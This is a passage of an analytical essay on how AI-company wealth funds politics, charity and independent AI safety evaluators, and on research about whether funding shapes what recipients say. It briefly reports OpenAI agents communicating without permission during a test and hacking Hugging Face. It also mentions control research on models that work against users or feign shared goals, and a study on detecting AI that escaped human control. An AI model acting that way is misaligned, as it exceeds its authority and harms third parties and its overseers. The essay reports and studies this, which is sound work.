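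The election also made Leading the Future much less likely to get a bill from Congress that overrides state AI laws without replacing them, because Republicans no longer control the House. A compromise that pairs preemption with federal safeguards is still possible, and both networks say they could accept one.

### Whose names the public can see

The donations that Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and Amodei made to super PACs are public record. Public First Action, which wants AI companies to be more transparent, has been less transparent about its donors than the opposing side. It is a 501(c)(4) and does not disclose them. Anthropic's $20 million is public because Anthropic announced it. Public First Action reported raising $80 million by the end of June, so as much as $60 million came from sources that voters may be unable to identify.

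Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action could not spend its $20 million gift on elections, but the gift can still help the group spend more on them. If the group would have spent $20 million on public education anyway, the gift pays for that work and frees the same amount of other donors' money for campaigns. Because a 501(c)(4) may campaign only as a secondary activity, spending more on education also allows it to spend more on elections. The restriction has a real effect only if the group would otherwise have spent less on education.

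Leading the Future faces a different complaint about secrecy, which appears to concern where its money went rather than who gave it. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, The Intercept found that the group routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

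The Campaign Legal Center objects to the spending on both sides. It argues that a few companies and rich individuals leave everyone else unheard, and that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". It cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area as evidence of what the public wants. It proposes stronger disclosure rules, real separation between super PACs and candidates, and an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending.

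Anthropic defends its spending by saying it could not "sit on the sidelines" while its opponents spent freely. Leading the Future defended its own by telling Axios that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so people who are serious about safety should build a broad coalition. By October the group had supported more than 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, which fits that explanation, though a donor who only wanted access to both parties would do the same.

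At least for AI and Congress in 2026, the midterms weaken the Center's claim that corporations usually get what they pay for, but not its case for disclosure. If a 501(c)(4) had to name the people behind its election spending, voters could see whether Public First's money comes mostly from worried researchers or from large shareholders in Anthropic. The Center's most ambitious proposal, a limit on donations, would have a larger and less predictable effect, because it would have stopped Andreessen's $25 million and most of the money other donors gave to counter him.

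## Safety evaluators and gifts from AI shareholders

Anthropic and its staff gave millions of dollars to political groups in 2026, but its founders have promised far more to charity. Some of the charitable money may reach safety evaluators, the organizations that test AI models for dangerous abilities and investigate when a model misbehaves. Several of the best-known evaluators are non-profits that depend on donations. If they accept these gifts, part of their funding will come from shareholders in the companies they evaluate.

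### Three new pools of money

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (Fore, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The founders could still change their minds. Fore cites critics who complain that most signatories of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their fortunes, have not yet done so.

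Anthropic's employees have promised shares too, and the company matches their gifts. Much of this stock will probably go into donor-advised funds, which make the gifts irrevocable.

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit parent, has the largest pool and owns 26% of the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that the foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company. Despite its name, it is legally a public charity, so it does not have to pay out 5% of its assets each year as a private foundation must. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman’s desk".

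OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, sees the charity's close tie to the company as an advantage, because the charity's stake is worth more when the company does well. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark is also funded by the profits of companies it controls, but it has a fully independent board. California took a similar approach in the 1990s, when non-profit health insurers became for-profit companies and separate foundations received the charitable assets.

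Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Staff could sell 10% of their shares that day, as Dina reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027 and has cut the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

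The gifts so far are much smaller than the amounts promised. OpenAI made $7.5 million in grants in 2024, and in December 2025 its foundation announced $40.5 million for more than 200 non-profits. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 and has committed $25 billion, with no dates given, to health and to "technical solutions to AI resilience". Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in non-profits. That money comes from the company, and its founders do not appear to have published a total for their own giving.

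### How Ransohoff reaches $37 billion a year

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, tried to estimate how much gifts from AI shareholders could add to American philanthropy. Her estimate in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) is based on the AI companies' valuations in May.

| Pool | Calculation | Charitable assets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | About $220 billion |
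| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of a 13% stake in $900 billion | About $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An outside estimate of $20–40 billion at a $350 billion valuation, adjusted upwards | About $60 billion |
| Total | | About $370 billion |

She then assumed that the donors would want to spend 10% a year, which gives $37 billion a year. US charitable giving is about $600 billion a year, so this would increase it by about 6%. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving has since cited roughly $40 billion a year, but his figure isn't independent support for hers, because he was describing her model and his organization expects to handle some of the money.

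The assumed 10% annual payout rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Ransohoff calls it conservative because foundations pay out 5–9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%. But very large foundations tend to spend more slowly. Fortune (2026) cites research in which 17 of the 40 largest US foundations averaged less than 5% over five years. The OpenAI Foundation holds 60% of the total assets in Ransohoff's table, and its planned $1 billion is less than half a percent of what it holds. If it spent only $1 billion a year while the Anthropic donors spent 10%, the yearly total would be $16 billion.

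Ransohoff acknowledges that donors could spend more slowly and that either company could do poorly. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* accepts 10% as a reasonable guess but warns that the range of outcomes is much wider than one figure suggests, because it depends on the valuations of two volatile companies. Anthropic's shares showed this volatility on their first day of trading, when they reached $114.99 and closed at just over $97, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). On Ransohoff's assumption that the founders had pledged about a tenth of the company, the value of their pledge fell by roughly $30 billion within hours.

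### What happens if share prices halve

If donors spend a fixed percentage of their assets and nearly all of those assets are AI shares, their giving rises and falls with the share price.

| Scenario | Assets | Yearly payout | Yearly giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransohoff's estimate | $370 billion | 10% | $37 billion |
| Prices halve | $185 billion | 10% | $18.5 billion |
| Prices halve and donors become cautious | $185 billion | 5% | $9.3 billion |
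| Donors sell half their shares, then prices halve | $277.5 billion | 10% | $27.8 billion |
| Prices double and donors hurry | $740 billion | 15% | $111 billion |

The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". It warns that a crash in those valuations would shrink the budget for checking AI just as the need for checks grew. That would be right if an AI disaster caused the crash, or if companies short of money cut corners on safety. But if valuations fell because the technology had stopped improving, there might be less to check.

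The danger is also smaller than the amounts suggest. In November 2025 Coefficient granted $36.6 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, which is about 0.1% of $37 billion. Even if giving halved, the donors could afford 500 such grants every year. Evaluators would run short of money only if donors cut their funding before cutting other causes, which is possible because few donors understand what evaluators do.

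A damning report could also cost an evaluator money directly. Suppose an evaluator receives $20 million a year from Anthropic shareholders who give away a fixed share of their wealth, and its report on Anthropic lowers the share price by 10%. It would lose about $2 million a year. If the donors were offended and stopped giving, it would lose all $20 million, so it has much more reason to worry about offending them than about lowering the share price.

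Cash reserves help with both problems. If gifts to this evaluator halved, a $20 million reserve would cover the annual $10 million shortfall for two years. If gifts stopped, it would last one year. Selling the shares early protects the funding from donors, as the fourth row of the table shows. The Future of Life Institute did the same with cryptocurrency in 2021, when it sold Vitalik Buterin's donation instead of waiting for a better price.

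Anthropic's staff could not do the same on the first day because they had to keep 90% of their shares. The OpenAI Foundation has had longer to sell but has more reason to keep its shares, because they tie it to the company. Eyes on OpenAI wants the foundation to diversify in case the AI boom ends.

### Who investigated OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents communicated without permission during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

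METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. They needed AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they warn that it was often unreliable. Perrigo points out in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026) that this could weaken the investigation. Even if the investigators had paid for the credits, they would still have depended on AI to read the transcripts.

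Coefficient gave Redwood its $36.6 million grant for research on controlling AI systems that may be working against their users, and on models that only pretend to share their trainers' goals. Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, once owned shares in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Any influence from that history would presumably have made the investigators harsher towards OpenAI, but they praised its openness. Nothing suggests that the donors had any part in the work.

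OpenAI had far more control over the investigation than any donor:

- It chose the dates that the investigators could examine.
- It kept earlier incidents in training, its own investigation and its planned fixes outside their scope.
- It could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general terms of the arrangement.
- It commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

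The investigators had some protection because they could describe the terms of their access and tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They reported that it had not, except where noted. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, and the second time it gave them a fuller set of transcripts because they had complained about gaps.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR needs good working relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say these concerns "impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been different. METR deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, which is much like a funding effect except that METR risked losing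 access rather than money.

OpenAI extended this kind of access in November 2026, when it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Sam Altman's promise to give outsiders the same access as employees. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which makes refusing more embarrassing for OpenAI.

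Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

### What evaluators will accept

METR has the strictest known rule. According to its *Why donate?*, METR cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company ...". Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She listed this among METR's conflicting incentives, so the stricter rule addressed a problem METR had already identified.

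| Organization | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No payment for assessments; accepts free credits and access | Refused | METR; Wijk and colleagues |
| Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI | Accepted, for example from Google | Rule unclear | Epoch AI |
| Redwood Research | Rule unclear | Rule unclear | – |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | Rule unclear | No published policy in March 2026 | Transformer |
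| Tarbell, which publishes Transformer | Refused from frontier developers | Refused for now | Transformer |

Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with government agencies and worked with OpenAI on a mathematics test for AI models. Its looser rule is easier to defend than it would be at METR, because Epoch mostly measures trends and does not judge whether a company is safe. Still, companies that sell models have an interest in how well those models score.

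METR's rule prevents the most obvious conflict of interest but not others. The words "at the direction of" should cover an Anthropic employee who recommends a grant from a donor-advised fund. But the rule does not mention former employees, who may own just as many shares, or outside investors such as Jaan Tallinn. An employee could also give to a general AI safety fund whose managers then choose to fund METR. METR would be following its rule, but its budget would depend partly on Anthropic's share price.

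METR also promises that its reports on companies will disclose any conflict it cannot remove. That helps with conflicts METR knows about, but it may not know who gave to an intermediary or what shares that donor owns.

### When does a reviewer have a financial interest?

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and recommended that major developers have independent bodies review their safety claims. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, the policy requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

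Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, acknowledged on the website LessWrong that many Anthropic employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a "major source of donations" for possible reviewers. The policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic, but the company's staff may soon provide much of the reviewers' funding.

Whether such gifts break the rule depends on what "financial interest" means. A non-profit that holds Anthropic shares clearly has one, and it could come to hold them by accepting a gift of stock and not selling it immediately. A non-profit that receives cash from an Anthropic employee owns no part of the company, but its budget may fall when the share price does, and it has a reason to keep the employee happy. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing a limit. For example, it could adopt the Society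 of General Internal Medicine's 5% cap and exclude any reviewer that gets more than 5% of its income from Anthropic's staff and investors, directly or through a fund.

A strict limit would also exclude some of the best-qualified reviewers, because AI safety is a small field with close ties to Anthropic. Anthropic would have to choose between reviewers who understand its models and reviewers with no connection to it, at least until other donors or governments paid to train more people.

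### The case for taking the money

Berger's argument is mostly about speed. He told Smith that governments will not move as fast as AI, and said of the companies that "you don’t necessarily want them regulating themselves". He also said that public safety institutes had struggled to keep staff and that Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Regulators could later hire the experts that donors are paying for now.

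He has an interest in this answer because he runs the organization that funded Redwood, but the July investigation supports it. OpenAI let the investigators in less than three weeks after the attack, and they already knew how to study misbehaving agents. An official inquiry would first have had to find people with that expertise, possibly at METR and Redwood.

Evaluators also compete with AI companies for staff. Barnes wrote that METR's recruitment depends partly on its fundraising because the companies pay so much. An evaluator that turns down AI money may have to rely on researchers who could earn several times as much at the company they are checking. Losing them to that company would also harm the evaluator's independence.

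Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has sharply criticized effective altruism, would welcome Anthropic's staff giving money to improve their own industry. He told Transformer that the staff know more about AI than about most other causes. More donors would also make evaluators less dependent on Coefficient.

### The case against it

Wenar also sees the danger of people tied to AI companies paying for those companies' supervision. He doubts that donors and evaluators can resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is accountable to someone.

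Critics quoted by Transformer expect donors to fund groups that suit them. Karnofsky has argued for encouraging companies to reduce risks in ways "that don’t slow them down". An Anthropic employee who agrees with him could sincerely support an evaluator that tests models and decline to support MIRI, which wants to stop AI development. If thousands of employees made that choice, groups that help companies release models safely would grow much faster than groups that question whether anyone should build them, even if no evaluator changed what it wrote.

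Evaluators could also lose the public's trust. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that opponents could easily portray groups with AI money as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". When OpenAI offered $2 million for research on AI's harms, some critics called the programme "grantwashing" and feared that it would create conflicts of interest for researchers.

An organization can accept a gift and still criticize the donor. PICO California, a network of community and faith groups, accepted $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation and said it would stay in the coalition that criticizes the foundation. But unlike PICO, an evaluator that wants to examine OpenAI's unreleased models needs the company's permission to do its work.

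The money is therefore worth taking for general work, such as training researchers and developing tests, if recipients sell any shares immediately and name their large donors publicly. An evaluator should not take money from people at a company it is about to evaluate. METR's rule comes closest to this but is broader, because METR may be asked to evaluate any of the leading companies.

### Four possible remedies

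**Bans on gifts from company staff** can start immediately and cost nothing to administer. Evaluators could close the main gaps in METR's rule by also barring gifts from former employees who still own shares, and by asking any fund that supports them how much of its money comes from AI shareholders. But if every evaluator adopted a ban before other funding arrived, the field would shrink or depend even more on Coefficient.

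**Pooled funds** put a manager between the donor and the evaluator. Coefficient runs an AI safety fund for donors who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation offer similar services. An Anthropic employee who gives to such a fund can't easily punish an evaluator for an unfavorable report. But the fund's managers may still want to please their largest donors, and a fund that holds mostly Anthropic shares is as exposed to the share price as any single donor. A better fund would sell donated shares as soon as it received them, promise grants for several years and exclude AI companies' staff from its board.

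**A levy** would make the companies pay without letting them choose who receives the money. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already gets its funding from fees on the firms it regulates. Dina reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would have raised $16.3 million from Anthropic alone in those six months, almost half of Redwood's grant. Revenue usually changes less abruptly than share prices, and a company that disliked a report could not cancel its next payment. The company could still lobby the legislature to lower the rate, and somebody independent would have to decide which evaluators to hire.

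**Public funding** has no link to AI shares and is evaluators' best defence against charges of bias. Britain showed that a government can fund evaluation when it set up Ian Hogarth's taskforce. But public bodies struggle to match the industry's salaries, and a new government can cut the budget of an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders could detect AI systems that had escaped human control. They concluded that sustained funding from outside the industry would help independent monitors more than any other structural change, and they think philanthropy could pay for such monitoring now. A gift from an Anthropic founder would be philanthropy but hardly non-industry money, so their proposal depends on which philanthropists pay.

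A levy would suit evaluators best in the long run, because it grows with the industry and no donor can withdraw it. But it needs a law, and the US Congress has not yet agreed on even basic rules for AI. Until Congress passes one, the most practical improvement is a pooled fund that sells its shares early and limits donors' influence.

None of the four would have given the investigators of the July incident more control over their report, because OpenAI decided what they could see and publish. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with access to training data and the ability to run the models involved. If the law required companies to grant that access, an evaluator could publish a harsh report without worrying that the companies wouldn't invite it back.

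## Whether funding changes what recipients say

METR's investigators admitted that wanting good relations with AI companies had affected some of their judgement calls. Few people who depend on donations admit to similar influence, and many may not notice it in themselves. Researchers therefore usually have to look beyond recipients' own accounts to infer whether money changes what they say.

Agreement between donors and recipients is weak evidence that funding changes what recipients say, because the same agreement would appear if donors chose groups that already shared their views.

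### How to separate the two

Suppose a donor who wants governments to license AI models starts funding ten think tanks. A researcher counts how many of their reports support licensing, and does the same for ten similar think tanks the donor doesn't fund.

| | Reports for licensing before the grants | Reports for licensing after the grants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded think tanks | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
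| Unfunded think tanks | 40% | 50% | +10 points |

The gap in support for licensing between funded and unfunded think tanks was 20 points before the grants and 25 points after. The unfunded think tanks also moved 10 points towards licensing, perhaps because a new model alarmed everyone. Only the 5-point increase in the gap could be a funding effect.

Even those 5 points measure the effect of the grants only if both groups would have moved equally without them. They might not have, because a donor may pick think tanks that are already changing their positions. The best way to guard against this is to study a funding shock, when money starts or stops for a reason unrelated to what the recipients say.

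The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in November 2022 comes close to a natural test of whether funding changes what recipients say. FTX's charitable fund had supported AI safety groups, and it vanished because of fraud at the exchange, not because of the groups' work. ChatGPT came out the same month and changed the AI debate, so a researcher would still need to compare FTX's grantees with similar groups that had never taken its money. Good Ventures' withdrawal from several causes in 2024 doesn't provide such a test, because it dropped groups over the subjects they worked on.

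### Corporate charity and committee seats

The most careful measurements concern large American companies, whose charitable foundations must list their grants on public tax returns. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) used those returns to test whether companies give for political reasons. It used lobbying disclosures to identify the issues that mattered to each company, and committee assignments to identify the members of Congress who dealt with them.

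When a change of committee made a member of Congress important to a company, the company's foundation tended to give more to charities in the member's district, even though those charities needed no more help than before. When a junior successor replaced a member who had left Congress, giving fell for a time. A non-profit was also more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant if a politician sat on its board, after allowing for its size, state and type of work.

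The economists estimated how much corporate charity is political by comparing it with companies' political action committee (PAC) donations to candidates, which they assumed were entirely political. When the number of a company's issues before a member of Congress's committees rose by 1%, PAC donations rose by 0.637% and charitable gifts by 0.040%. If political charity responds as strongly as PAC donations, 6.3% of the charity is political (0.040 divided by 0.637). That share of all US corporate charity in 2014 is about $1.1 billion, 2.5 times what corporate PACs gave candidates in a year.

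The estimate is sensitive to that last assumption. If a committee seat raises the value of PAC donations twice as much as that of charitable gifts, the political share doubles to 12.6%. Either way, the study examines donors' motives, so it cannot show that any charity changed its opinions. Many local charities also have no opinion on federal policy for donations to change.

### Comments on proposed rules

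In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues examined what grant recipients said in public comments on proposed US federal rules. Agencies normally allow 30 to 60 days for these comments and must consider them. The economists matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with foundation grants. Their sample included 892 large companies and about 11,000 non-profits that had received a grant from at least one corporate foundation.

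The main test compares each pair of company and non-profit with the same pair in other years, so lasting agreement between the two does not show up as an effect of donations. For example, a drug company may support medical charities that would comment on health rules anyway. In an average year, 17.5 of every 10,000 possible pairs commented on the same rule. A donation in the same year or the year before added about 13 per 10,000, an increase of 76%.

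The increase was still 46% in a stricter version that also allows for years in which either party was unusually active. In that version, donations made the year after the comments had no detectable link with them. If the company and the non-profit had simply been moving towards the same subjects, later donations should have predicted the comments too.

The evidence that donations change what non-profits say is weaker. Text-comparison software measured the wording of each donor and non-profit pair's comments as 6.1% of a standard deviation more similar after a donation than the pair's own average. That shift is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 13%. A separate test of tone found no sign that non-profits moved closer to their donors' attitude towards a rule. Funded non-profits clearly comment more often on rules that their donors care about, but the statistics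 don't establish that they switch positions.

Regulators seemed to notice the grantees' comments. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's own comment. In these cases, agencies that name commenters also cited the company about a third more often. Accounting for the company's lobbying spending did not change these results, although outsiders cannot see every contact between a company and an agency.

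### Changed minds or louder voices?

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Non-profits may be selling comments they would not otherwise have written. Or a company may find a non-profit that already agrees with it about a particular rule and pay for the staff time to write a comment. The economists cannot fully rule out the second, more innocent explanation, which would require companies to select non-profits very quickly and precisely. They point out that even in that case, officials who don't know about the grant can be misled into treating the comment as independent support.

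In some individual cases, recipients have changed their message. An American association of children's dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but after a $1 million gift from Coca-Cola's foundation, it called the evidence "unclear". The Florida state conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light and filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material.

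Some donors also punish disagreement. Peabody Coal stopped funding the NAACP's St Louis branch after the branch criticized fossil fuels in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency, and explained that it gave money only "to our friends". Journalists and campaigners looking for scandals uncovered many such cases, so they don't show how common this is.

Non-profits devoted to research or policy were less likely than others to start commenting because of a gift, though the difference was barely significant. This is mildly reassuring for think tanks. They comment a good deal without any encouragement, so a gift has less effect on whether they comment.

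### Self-censorship among nuclear analysts

Comparing published comments misses any report that someone decided not to write. Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation?*, looked for such omissions in research on nuclear weapons policy. They checked the donors of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks and conducted interviews about how the money affected the think tanks' work. Effectively all the think tanks took money from companies that build nuclear weapon systems or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. About 58% listed donations from such companies and 91% from such governments.

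The two researchers describe three ways in which funding narrows debate:

- **Censorship:** a funder or manager stops or alters a piece of work.
- **Self-censorship:** analysts avoid a conclusion or a subject because they expect trouble.
- **Perspective filtering:** funders support some ways of seeing the problem and leave others without money.

They consider perspective filtering the most important. It is mostly a selection effect because, by their account, donors rarely press analysts to change a conclusion but largely decide who gets paid to write. An analyst who wants to abolish nuclear weapons may never get the job, and one who does get it may never feel any pressure because they already think deterrence works.

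Interviews are probably the best way to study self-censorship, since it leaves no written record. But they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and they can't show how often self-censorship happens. Donor lists can't show that either, because if every think tank takes money from interested parties, there are none without such funding to compare them with.

This is partly because the study defines interested parties broadly. It counts 39 countries, including every NATO member at the time, so a small grant from Denmark's foreign ministry puts a think tank in the same group as one that depends on arms makers. Sorting the think tanks by the share of their income from such sources would be a better test, but many of them don't publish the amounts.

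In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of only two large foundations that supported nuclear policy research, announced that it would stop because the work had too little impact. A researcher could check whether its former grantees became less critical of deterrence when they had to find other funders, and compare them with groups that MacArthur had never supported.

Egeland and Pelopidas follow a stricter rule in their own work. In *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis*, they say that their programme at Sciences Po in Paris refuses money from nuclear weapons stakeholders, and they call for more openness about who funds such analysis.

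### What studies of AI have measured

Research on AI has mostly counted financial ties or described methods of influence, without testing what the money changed. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They found that more than half of the AI academics at four leading universities whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The count dates from before ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that these ties were normal in the field, but it did not show what the academics would have written without them.

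Wei and colleagues addressed influence more directly by interviewing 17 experts. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small circle of people at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large percentage had. Their ties to a company had not stopped them from criticizing companies in general, but nobody knows how many others had gone quiet and so were not in that circle.

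The interviews are good evidence of which channels informed people worry about, but they don't measure how strong any channel is, and the experts were not a random sample. Gifts from unnamed supporters of RAND paid for the study.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of industry interference, such as lobbying, ignoring existing laws and funding research, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 reported instances. The most common justification for weaker rules, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

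The total depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. They gathered 25 through their own discussions of the subject, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around AI summits and negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the Reuters reports. Labeling the articles also required much interpretation. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

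Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether any mechanism affected regulation. Their list of mechanisms is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't justify concluding that governments should treat capture by AI companies as an emergency. That conclusion may be right, but it needs evidence about outcomes.

The lab's own funding shows how hard it is to judge a publication's independence from its content. The lab's donors include the AI Collaborative of the Omidyar Group, part of Pierre Omidyar's network of organizations. Another part of the network bought shares in Anthropic, one of the companies the paper criticizes. The investment evidently did not protect Anthropic from criticism. But Omidyar's organizations want to limit the industry's power, so much of the paper also fits its donor's views.

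### Larry Ellison and the Tony Blair Institute

The Tony Blair Institute is an AI policy organization that grew enormously after one donor's gifts, a case these studies lack. Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, founded it in 2016 to advise governments. Its largest donor is Larry Ellison, who co-founded the software company Oracle and still leads and owns a large part of it. Oracle sells databases and cloud computing to governments and rents out computing power for AI, so it can gain directly if governments follow advice to adopt more of this technology.

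In September 2025 the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the *New Statesman* reported that Ellison's foundation had given the institute $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and had since promised another $218 million, for a total of about £257 million. Over the same period the institute grew from about 200 staff to nearly 1,000.

Former employees told the reporters that the institute and Oracle worked so closely on technology policy that it was hard to tell them apart. Some who had advised governments in poorer countries described promoting Oracle's services, or recommending AI and other technology that did not suit local conditions. The institute replied that it is separate from Oracle and denied that it exists to advance the company's business.

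Much of the institute's enthusiasm for technology can be explained without its funding. In 2006, 15 years before the large gifts began, Blair's government passed a law to introduce identity cards, so he did not need Ellison to persuade him that states should collect and use more data. In February 2025 Ellison told Blair on stage in Dubai that governments should bring their national data together for AI to use. That month the institute published a plan for a British national data library, but the Labour Party had already promised one in its 2024 manifesto.

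The alleged promotion of Oracle is harder to explain this way, because someone who believes in digital government has no particular reason to favour one supplier. The former employees saw the work from the inside, so their testimony is more informative than a comparison of Ellison's speeches with the institute's reports. But some may have been unhappy there, and colleagues with no complaint had less reason to talk to a reporter.

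The institute could largely settle whether Ellison's money changed its advice by publishing the suppliers it recommended to governments before and after 2021. If Oracle's share of those recommendations rose much faster than its share of similar consultancies' recommendations, belief in technology would not be enough to explain the rise. Even if it did not, Ellison's money let the institute promote its existing opinions much more widely. Governments that hear from the institute may not realize how much its staff of nearly 1,000 depends on his funding.

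### From companies to private donors

Ellison is a private donor, but he resembles the companies in *Hall of Mirrors* because he still runs a business that needs customers and favourable rules. The evidence about commercial motives applies only weakly to a founder who has sold every share, since he has no product for grantees to promote and no ruling to win before a deadline. It applies somewhat more to a donor who holds shares in a company that others run, since he gains when the share price rises but has less reason to help the company win a particular contract.

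The recipient's fear of losing money carries over much better. The St Louis branch lost its grant because it had displeased Peabody, and a think tank can also displease a donor who owns no shares. Staff who want to keep such a donor will be careful about his beliefs and reputation instead of his profits. The pressure may feel much the same to someone trying to publish an unwelcome finding.

Private donors may have even more power than companies to influence what recipients say. The companies that Bertrand and colleagues studied each gave an average of $9 million a year, divided among all their recipients, while Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's income from 2019 to 2021. A charity can survive losing one corporate grant more easily than a think tank can survive losing its only large funder.

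The method used on corporate grants could also miss this kind of dependence. It compares a donor and recipient with themselves in other years, which detects influence that rises and falls with the gifts. If one donor has supported a think tank every year since it opened, and its staff have always been careful not to offend him, the comparison would find no effect, however strong his influence was, because nothing changes from one year to the next.

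The corporate studies also do not include personal fortunes. Bertrand and colleagues excluded executives' large personal gifts because they could not trace them. Rich individuals rarely file comments on proposed rules, so researchers would have to compare grantees' reports with the donors' essays and interviews. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Andreessen have said enough in public to make that possible. Dating the first gift would be harder if the money passed through a donor-advised fund or a 501(c)(4) group.
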